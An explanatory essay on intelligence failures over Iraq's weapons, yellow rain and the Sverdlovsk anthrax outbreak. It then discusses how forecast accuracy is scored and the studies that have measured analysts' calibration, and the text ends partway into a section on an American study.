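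Three official inquiries then read the secret files, so outsiders can trace almost every step by which these claims were passed on. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the agencies' main conclusions were "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Five days later a British committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published its findings, usually known as the Butler Review. In 2005 an American commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments, according to the Arms Control Association.

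### Deployable within 45 minutes

On 24 September 2002, the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), which is the Butler Review's formal name, shows how the claim got there:

1. An Iraqi told an established source of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, how long troops needed to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack.
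2. SIS reported an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45.
3. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, wrote on 9 September that munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes".
4. The dossier's drafters kept only the 45 minutes.
5. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated the figure, and some newspapers applied it to ballistic missiles.

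The JIC's staff believed the report referred to battlefield munitions, such as artillery shells, which soldiers would move from a store near the front to their units. They left this out of both the assessment and the dossier. They later admitted that they didn't know which munitions the report referred to, or where they would be moved from and to.

Forty-five minutes is unremarkable for shells, and a well-organised army might hope to do better. The report mattered to specialists mainly because it suggested that Iraq already kept such munitions near its troops. A shell threatens soldiers a few dozen kilometres away, whereas Iraq's longest-range missile could fly 650 kilometres. On the morning the dossier came out, a speaker on BBC radio picked out two of its more dramatic claims, the 45 minutes and Iraq's ability to reach British bases on Cyprus. A listener could easily have combined them.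 Even the prime minister, Tony Blair, said he hadn't known until after the war that the figure referred to battlefield weapons.

Tim Dowse, a senior British official, later said the JIC had treated the claim as extra detail about how Iraq controlled its forces, and that the JIC's main judgments didn't depend on it. That is a reasonable defence of the JIC's analysis but not of the dossier, because readers could not have known that its most memorable number was a minor detail.

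The source's good record was also less reassuring than it seemed. Others had corroborated his reports on different subjects, but here he was quoting a new informant with links to the Iraqi opposition. SIS warned readers about those links, and after the war it came to doubt one of the people in the reporting chain.

Some specialists had objected to the draft before it was published. Brian Jones, who ran the branch of British defence intelligence that dealt with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, came back from leave six days before publication and found his staff worried about it. He complained in writing that it failed to distinguish between the two types of weapon. He also thought its wording on chemical weapons was too certain. His managers told him that a secret report, which he wasn't allowed to see, justified the wording. The report came from a new source whom SIS was anxious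 to protect, and SIS withdrew it as unreliable in July 2003. Butler's committee concluded that Jones had been right on both points and that somebody should have shown his experts the report.

### Curveball

The American claim about biological weapons depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. He said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one killed 12 workers. A foreign intelligence service, which the press later identified as Germany's, was questioning him and would not let the Americans do so. It sent accounts of what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

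The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Silberman-Robb report, found that the Pentagon's agency had not tried to check Curveball's honesty. Its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and thought that validating him was the analysts' job. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. The commission describes only one meeting between Curveball and an American before the war. In May 2000, a Defense Department employee working with the CIA tried to find out whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent, but the result was inconclusive.

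People raised doubts about him for almost three years.

| When | The doubt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American who met him noticed a hangover, and good English that the foreign service had said he didn't speak | He mentioned it informally to CIA officials |
| Early 2001 | The foreign service called him "out of control" and couldn't find him | The CIA told its own weapons analysts but not other agencies |
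| 2001 | Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | It also thought much of his story true, and analysts kept their confidence in him |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service questioning him told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator | The division chief passed it on but assumed that there were other sources |
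| December 2002 | A senior officer in that division argued that nobody should rely on him | A weapons analyst won the argument, and a memo the next day played down the doubts |
| January 2003 | The CIA's office in the country concerned warned that nobody had been able to verify his reports | The deputy director asked the weapons analyst, who vouched for him |

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations Security Council. The National Security Archive describes him holding up a vial of powder to show how little of a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. He and his staff had spent several days at the CIA removing doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball.

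The witnesses disagree about whether the CIA's leaders were warned about Curveball before the speech. The division chief said that he crossed Curveball's material out of a draft and warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, who replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also said that he raised the problem with the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin didn't remember the meeting, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. Two colleagues recalled the division chief telling them about the conversation with McLaughlin, which supports his account, but only secondhand.

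The WMD Commission found that criticism of Curveball "grew less pointed" when people put it in writing and as it rose through the CIA. The doubts lost detail as they were relayed, just as the claims did. In one email, the senior officer who later argued against using Curveball wrote that he had been "embellishing, a bit", although her colleague had heard the words "crazy" and "fabricator".

The October estimate attributed its claims about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", but the three sources besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. One of the three retracted his story after the war. Another had been introduced by an Iraqi exile group, and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. The agency hadn't withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it, and it also got into Powell's speech. An agency official who knew about the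 fabrication notice attended two meetings on the speech but didn't realise that the information came from this man. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", but the analysts apparently meant only that the factories he described could work.

Curveball's influence spread to subjects on which he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. After the invasion, investigators learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was abroad when the accident supposedly happened. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports in May.

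SIS had relied on a source who was evidently the same man. In mid-2004 it still thought it was too early to dismiss everything he had said, but it had found an error in the reports. The factories he described would have made a wet slurry, which doesn't keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. So even if he had been honest, his evidence would not have supported the British claim that Iraq had recently made stocks.

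### The aluminium tubes

At the start of 2001, the American agencies agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. They then learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, according to The New York Times. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were casings for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

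Each explanation predicted something about the order.

| Feature | What a centrifuge would need | What a rocket would need | What Iraq ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A wider tube with thinner walls, in an efficient design | The dimensions of Iraq's existing Nasser 81 rocket | Exactly the dimensions of the Nasser 81 |
| Metal | A strong alloy, such as this one | A strong alloy; at least 14 countries used this one in rockets | The same alloy that Iraq used in the Nasser 81 |
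| Precision | Even greater precision than Iraq specified | Less precision, unless cautious engineers were copying a foreign design | Very precise tubes |
| Further work | As little as possible | Little | Tubes that a centrifuge builder would have to shorten and machine inside and out |
| Quantity | 10,000 to 14,000 machines for one bomb a year | Tens of thousands of casings | 60,000 tubes, and later 100,000 |

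The tubes' size and the further work needed to use them in centrifuges strongly favour rockets. Iraq would have had little reason to buy very precise tubes and then grind metal off both surfaces. The quantity also favours rockets, since the Energy Department calculated that Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run. The metal hardly favours either explanation, although the CIA treated it as a sign of a nuclear purpose.

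The CIA reasoned that Iraq would build whatever centrifuges it could, not the best design, and the only ones it had built without much foreign help were old designs with thick aluminium rotors. The tubes' precision was also hard to explain if they were meant for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had used less precise tubes in the same rockets, and that engineers had tightened the specifications partly because they feared their superiors.

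The CIA didn't seek evidence that could have settled whether Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges or rockets. Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket was probably a copy of an Italian one, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It relied instead on the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought a rocket use "highly unlikely" but didn't know the Nasser 81's dimensions, which the Energy Department had circulated to other agencies a year earlier. The intelligence estimate also cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* attributes much of the failure to technical incompetence, including simple numerical mistakes.

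The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau both dissented on the tubes in the October estimate. The State Department's bureau also disputed the larger conclusion, and the president's summary of the estimate included its view that Iraq was making "at most, a limited" nuclear effort. The disagreement was less visible in other documents. In an assessment written shortly before the estimate, the CIA described those who thought the tubes were for rockets merely as "some" in the intelligence community, but introduced the Army's analysts as the "national experts". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that officials making the public case for war played down the dissents.

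The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. Its analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. A reader who counted agencies would therefore have seen only one dissent from the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, even though two agencies had rejected the main evidence for it.

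British analysts were more careful and wrote that they had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme. The dossier's drafters kept that caveat but left out how much machining the tubes would need for nuclear use, which made that use look more plausible.

### How uncertain steps became firm conclusions

Butler's committee found that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", risked becoming what everybody believed. Its clearest example is plague. In November 1990, with war approaching, British analysts had several reports that Iraq had turned plague into a weapon, all from one new source of unknown reliability. The government sensibly vaccinated its troops. Over the next twelve years, analysts received little further evidence, most of it old or unconvincing. In 2002 the JIC still wrote that Iraq "possibly" had plague, and defence intelligence wrote "probably".

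An estimate can lose a lot of probability this way without anyone noticing. Suppose that a claim about a mobile weapons factory depends on four steps: the informant saw it, the people in between reported him correctly, the equipment was for weapons, and the factory still exists. An analyst gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is

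0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If a conclusion depends on four steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones are correct, the chance that all four are correct is about 41 per cent. But if a different analyst handles each step and treats the previous conclusion as a fact, the last analyst will report 80 per cent. In the vocabulary that American agencies adopted later, 41 per cent is "unlikely", while 80 per cent is the border between "likely" and "very likely".

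If 80 per cent is instead each step's chance taken by itself, the chance that every step holds depends on how the steps are related. It is still 41 per cent if they are independent. It could be as high as 80 per cent if they tend to hold or fail together, for example because an honest informant would make several of them more likely, and as low as 20 per cent if each step fails in different circumstances.

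Repetition made the problem worse. The WMD Commission noted that frequent short articles in the president's daily briefing made claims seem confirmed even when the articles all came from one source. Suppose a report is three times as likely if a factory exists as if it doesn't, and a reader starts with even odds. One report raises the probability to 75 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 96 per cent. Three reports from Curveball should leave it at about 75, because if he invented the first he probably invented the others. In Britain, two main sources supplied about two-thirds of SIS's reports on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons in 2002. Two of its other main sources, whom SIS still trusted after the war, had given less worrying accounts.

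Analysts also counted evidence as confirmation when it merely fitted their theory. Everybody agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as a sign that Iraq intended to use them that way. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. When years of searching found no mobile factories, the agency told a senior official they must be "well hidden".

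Iraq's skill at hiding things was a good reason not to make much of a failed search, but it couldn't turn the failure into evidence of weapons. Suppose that analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that the factories exist, and that inspectors would find them only 30 per cent of the time if they did. After a failed search, the probability should fall to

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74.

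That is a small drop, but several failed searches in different places would add up.

### What better analysis would have changed

The analysts had good reasons for suspicion. In November 1990, American agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a much larger programme that had brought Iraq far closer. They had estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to about 30,000. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and only a handful of people around Saddam Hussein knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons. Other countries' intelligence services shared the suspicion. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors before the war, wrote that his gut feeling was that Iraq still had banned items.

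Butler's committee found that past underestimates influenced analysts for longer than past overestimates did. The WMD Commission accepted that the suspicion was reasonable at first but objected that it "hardened into a presumption". It thought the agencies could have been less wrong and, above all, more candid about how little they knew.

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the 2002 estimate as one of the main cases in his book on intelligence failures, which is reviewed in the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*. He argued that better methods would have lowered the analysts' confidence more than they would have changed the conclusion. This is plausible for chemical and biological weapons. If the four-step argument above has a 41 per cent chance of holding, and Iraq's history alone implies a 50 per cent chance that it had weapons even if the argument fails, the overall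 probability is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.5, or about 70 per cent. A careful analyst would still have written "likely", but with low confidence, whereas the actual estimate was made with high confidence.

Jervis's argument is weaker for nuclear weapons. The purpose of the tubes was mostly a technical question, and the facts needed to answer it were available in 2002. Without the tubes, the agencies would have had little reason to abandon their view that the programme was dormant. The State Department's intelligence bureau had the same evidence and kept that view.

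It is unclear how much a more cautious estimate would have affected the decision to go to war. Blair told Butler's committee that Iraq's programmes had not accelerated, but that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he was less willing to tolerate them. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, which criticises Jervis's account, notes that the American publicity campaign for the war began before the estimate was written. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments, but Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sudden shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The Energy Department analyst's admission makes it hard to rule out that some people anticipated what the government wanted without being asked.

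Governments had a chance to correct the estimates before the invasion. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found little. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that the Niger documents were fakes. One of the documents mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had received the documents five months earlier, but the CIA had been slow to examine them. Butler's committee was surprised that British officials had not re-examined their intelligence as the inspectors continued to find so little.

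## Yellow rain and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

United Nations inspectors could test some claims about Iraq before the war because Iraq let them in. When the United States accused the Soviet Union in the early 1980s of two breaches of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, outsiders could not visit the battlefields or the city involved. Independent scientists eventually tested both accusations. The first, about a poison called yellow rain, had almost no good evidence behind it. The second, about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, was right on the main point. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, did more than anyone to test both, and he doubted the second for years.

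### Haig's physical evidence

On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. According to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), the charge was that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce on grain and that can blister skin and cause internal bleeding.

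Reports by Haig and his successor, George Shultz, listed about 400 attacks between 1975 and mid-1982. Many of the witnesses were Hmong who had fled to camps in Thailand. The CIA had recruited the Hmong, a highland people, to fight communists in Laos. The witnesses usually described a yellow liquid that fell like rain.

In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, suggested that the refugees' symptoms matched trichothecene poisoning. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported finding three trichothecenes in a leaf and stem from Cambodia and none in vegetation from outside the attack area. A Rutgers University chemist also found trichothecenes in a powder that ABC News had brought back from a refugee camp.

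A correct prediction is weaker evidence if the laboratory might have detected the poison in any sample it tested. The highest level of trichothecenes the Minnesota laboratory reported in any sample was 143 parts per million, and some levels were a few parts per billion. The laboratory had published more than twenty papers in four years on work with much larger amounts, so residue on a flask could have produced a positive result.

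In February 1982 the intelligence agencies conceded in a secret estimate that their evidence of the Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense", though they found the case "thoroughly convincing". Haig had made the accusation publicly five months earlier without that caveat.

### What the yellow spots were

In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. American officials explained the pollen as part of the weapon. Watson told reporters that it carried the toxin into the lungs, and called the weapon a "very clever, clever mixture".

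Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf, which would be odd for something made in a Soviet factory and sprayed from a tank. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied Thai bees, said the spots were bee droppings when Meselson and a colleague described them to him.

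But nobody knew whether Asian honeybees ever produced enough droppings at once to look like rain. In March 1984, near Chiang Mai, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched bees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. A press report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, describes a shower in which a drop hit Meselson. Refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison.

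In 1976 villagers in Jiangsu Province, China, thought that yellow drops were poison sprayed on them by aircraft. Chinese scientists traced the drops to bees and published the finding in 1977, but Western investigators didn't hear of it until 1983.

This is very strong evidence about the samples, and it means that the government had no sample of the weapon it was describing. It doesn't quite prove that nobody used a poison, because some refugees described smoke or powder of other colours.

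### The toxins other laboratories couldn't find

Further tests for trichothecenes weakened the accusation. The controls in the table are comparison samples from people investigators had not classed as victims.

| Laboratory | What it tested | Positive for trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims | Nearly 40 per cent |
| University of Minnesota | Blood and urine from 146 controls | 24 people (16 per cent) |
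| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down | About 50 environmental and 20 blood, urine or tissue samples | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |

The Army and Porton Down also tested portions of the sample in which Minnesota had reported 143 parts per million. Both could have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any.

Defenders of the accusation replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes vanish from leaf surfaces within a week, but that makes Minnesota's results harder to explain, since its strongest sample was seven months old when it arrived. The blood tests are hard to explain for a similar reason. In monkeys, the main breakdown product of one trichothecene disappeared so fast that testing for it was useful only in the first six hours, and most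 refugees reached Thailand weeks after the supposed attacks.

The alleged victims tested positive more than twice as often as the controls, but the laboratory did not test matched pairs side by side. The difference could therefore reflect different diets or day-to-day variation in laboratory contamination. Haig and Shultz had reported that no controls were positive, but in 1987 an internal report by the Army's own medical intelligence centre listed the 24 positive controls and concluded that the blood and urine samples could not serve as evidence of toxin warfare.

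The critics weren't entirely consistent either. Meselson first suggested that the refugees had eaten mouldy grain, which would make the positive results correct but not evidence of an attack, and later that the results were false. Canadian scientists reported trichothecenes in 5 of 270 Thai people who had not claimed to be attacked, so both explanations may be partly right.

### Asking the refugees again

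In 1979 an Army medical team interviewed only refugees whom its Hmong interpreters picked out as eyewitnesses, and its second question was "Where were you when it happened?" Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, later analysed the records of 217 interviews from several investigations. According to Tucker, only 8 per cent of interviewees mentioned bloody vomiting, and just five people described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report. Guillemin was Meselson's wife and worked with him, so her analysis was hardly an independent check.

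The State and Defense Departments provided a better one by sending a joint team to Thailand in November 1983. One man had told earlier interviewers that he saw attacks and six deaths "with his own eyes", but he told the team he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on Phu Bia mountain, where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and had never seen one. After two years the team reported that the information on yellow rain was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government didn't publish this, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it from declassified telegrams.

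As of 2001, the United States had not withdrawn the accusation, and Watson and two other analysts still stood by it. The best argument for it is that bees fly all over Southeast Asia, whereas the reports came from war zones and matched known military operations. But matching reports to operations requires reliable dates, and the joint team found three neighbouring families who couldn't agree to within four months on when an attack had happened. The officials also noted that reports of deadly attacks fell sharply in 1983, and credited American pressure. Meselson replied that reports would also fall once interviewers stopped accepting them uncritically, so the decline doesn't favour either side.

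Tucker leaves open whether a different, unidentified chemical was used. More than half of the interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets, but nobody ever recovered a chemical munition, even though refugees brought out many samples of the yellow spots. On the intelligence services' scale, the toxin claim now rates a 5 (improbable), and the broader claim that some chemical was used perhaps a 4 (doubtful).

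Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, argued that the government was right to speak before it had proof, because thousands of people could have died while it waited. That risk was a good reason to raise an alarm and demand access to the sites, which Laos and Vietnam denied to United Nations investigators, but not to announce that the government already had the physical evidence.

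### An outbreak in a closed city

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city of 1.2 million that was closed to most foreigners. The disease mainly affects livestock, but people can catch it by touching infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in the bacteria's spores.

In October 1979, a CIA report found too little evidence to blame the outbreak on a weapons accident (reproduced in Wampler and Blanton 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). Analysts then re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted messages from spring 1979 and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and White House leaks made the accusation public before the answer arrived. Moscow replied that people had eaten meat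 from sick animals.

The CIA asked Meselson to help assess the evidence. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls that he took the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat seriously because new cases had appeared for six weeks, although textbooks gave an incubation time of five to seven days. Meat kept in a refrigerator could infect people long after a cloud of spores had blown away. The government's analysts faced the same problem and tried to resolve it by supposing that a cloud had infected the early victims and that contaminated meat had infected the later ones.

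In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States with photographs of damaged intestines and figures of 96 cases and 64 deaths. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and Meselson planned further study. The opening editorial in the same newsletter, *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (Federation of American Scientists, 1988), treated yellow rain and Sverdlovsk together and called the evidence for the American allegations "largely discredited". Meselson had just stepped down as the federation's chairman.

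He told Statecraft that he had "no great belief" either way at the time. A cable from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow partly supports him, since it records him saying it was "another question" whether the plausible Soviet explanation was truthful. But according to Wampler and Blanton, he testified to the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, which goes further than calling it possible.

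Some people in Sverdlovsk knew from the start that the meat story was false. Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues considered it "utter nonsense". They spent months seizing and testing meat anyway, and the KGB took the medical records from his office.

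### Where the victims had been

In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted that the military was to blame. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt. Meselson's team reached the city that June and returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in the journal Science, describe how they found the source:

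1. They obtained a list of 68 dead, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They removed three people whose preserved tissue didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man from the autopsy notes, which gave 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.
2. Guillemin and others asked relatives, friends and survivors where each patient had worked and spent the days before falling ill.
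3. They could map 66 patients, some of them survivors (the match with the number of deaths is a coincidence). Sixty had been in a narrow zone about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
4. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the zone. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first patient on record fell ill on 4 April.
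5. Airport records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the zone only on 2 April, when it did so for most of the day. During the rest of the month it blew that way in fewer than 2 per cent of reports.
6. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases followed the wind. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that autopsy notes and tissue kept by Russian pathologists also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The six weeks over which cases appeared turned out to be consistent with inhalation, because in old experiments on monkeys, spores had survived in the lungs for weeks and caused disease up to about 90 days later. Meselson and the government's analysts had both relied on an incubation time that was too short.

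The paper didn't settle how much anthrax had escaped. About 2 per cent of the workers in one factory building, 2.8 kilometres downwind, had died. If people differ greatly in susceptibility, as one large monkey study suggests, a dose of nine spores per worker could have caused these deaths, and a release of a few milligrams would have been enough. If everyone is equally susceptible and the spores are less deadly, as another study found, the release must have been about 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. American military intelligence had estimated up to 10 kilograms.

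The amount matters because the treaty allows vaccine research, which might involve a few milligrams but not kilograms. Meselson and colleagues left open what Compound 19 had been doing. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who defected in 1992, said it made anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. His account fits the map, but Western inspectors had not been allowed in to check it. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying that the site was responsible, and said his own computer analysis gave sabotage the highest score.

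### Why one test took so much longer

Scientists could test the yellow rain claim within a few years because samples could be taken abroad. Refugees gave the spots to officials from several countries, and Meselson got some of his from Australian and Canadian scientists, so no single government controlled the analysis. The witnesses and the bees were in Thailand, where investigators could question the witnesses again and examine the bees. However, no reliable observer had watched anyone collect the samples, which would have cast doubt on even a well-run positive test.

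The decisive evidence at Sverdlovsk was the addresses, workplaces and movements of several dozen people in a closed city. Some evidence was available to outsiders early on. In 1980, a Soviet veterinary journal named some of the affected villages, and Meselson noticed that four of them lay in a straight line, but he thought a highway might explain it. Comparing that line with wind records could have made him more suspicious of the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. But without the list of victims, he couldn't have shown that they had been along the line too.

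The sceptics of 1988 had good reason to distrust officials who wouldn't admit their mistake over yellow rain. But that mistake was evidence about the officials' reliability, and the Sverdlovsk accusation rested on separate evidence that needed its own grade. Doubting the officials also made it easier to believe the Soviet government, which had more to hide. Meselson was right that somebody had to go and look, but that took thirteen years, and the paper in Science came out more than fifteen years after the leak.

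## The accuracy of intelligence judgments

People remember the missile gap, yellow rain and Iraq's weapons because officials got them wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to how often analysts are right. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many scholars and officials think critics of American intelligence have generalised from a handful of cases. Nobody can say whether that is true, because the agencies don't systematically check how their estimates turn out. Researchers have checked one Canadian office's forecasts, and its analysts did far better than the famous failures would suggest.

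### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is only part of accuracy. A forecaster also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose three analysts each forecast whether each of ten unstable governments will fall within a year, and five do.

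| Analyst | Forecasts | What happened | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for all ten | Five fell | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for five | Four of the first five fell, and one of the others | Perfect | Good | 0.16 |
| Carol | 60% for five, 40% for five | All of the first five fell, and none of the others | Poor | Perfect | 0.16 |

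The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Ben missed by 0.2 on eight governments and by 0.8 on two:

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

Carol missed by 0.4 every time, and 0.4² is also 0.16. But anyone who knew her record would get more from her than from Ben. She is underconfident, and since everything she rates at 60 per cent happens, a reader can treat her 60 as near certainty. No such trick works on Ben's forecasts, because nobody can tell in advance which of his 80s will fail. (In practice ten forecasts would be far too few to establish anybody's record.)

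### The Canadian forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government from 2005 to 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts put a number from 0 to 10 beside each forecast. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then worked out what had happened. As a test, both experts checked the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 per cent.

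The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Somebody who knew only how often the events happened overall, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination improved on this by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration cost them 0.016:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

Most of the calibration error was underconfidence like Carol's, though much milder. It was worse on hard questions and on the ones that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability with a more extreme one, so that 75 per cent became 90 and 90 became 100. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They had chosen the correction using the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other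 agencies to study their own records before copying it.

These results are surprisingly good. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were overconfident, and that even the best of them explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The Canadian analysts explained 76 per cent. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are more careful because they must defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous. But the two groups answered different questions, and the Canadians' may have been easier.

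The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), covered 3,622 forecasts and translated words such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, with some underconfidence. Easy topics didn't seem to be the main reason for the good results. The analysts did as well on their key judgments, which appear at the front of a report, as they did overall. However, Mandel and Barnes could score only 2,013 of the forecasts, or 56 per cent, and a forecast that is too vague to score can't count against the analyst who made it.

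Mandel and Tetlock, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that agencies train analysts to avoid overconfidence but virtually ignore underconfidence. They worry that this training will just make analysts hedge more. The Canadian evidence supports their complaint. But a warning about underconfidence would not have suited the people who wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq, and Mandel and Barnes themselves think overconfidence usually does more damage.

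### A less flattering American result

American intelligence reports normally express forecasts in words, which makes them harder to score. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. They also put the questions to a secret prediction market, where intelligence staff use points to trade shares in whether an event will happen. The share price serves as the group's probability.

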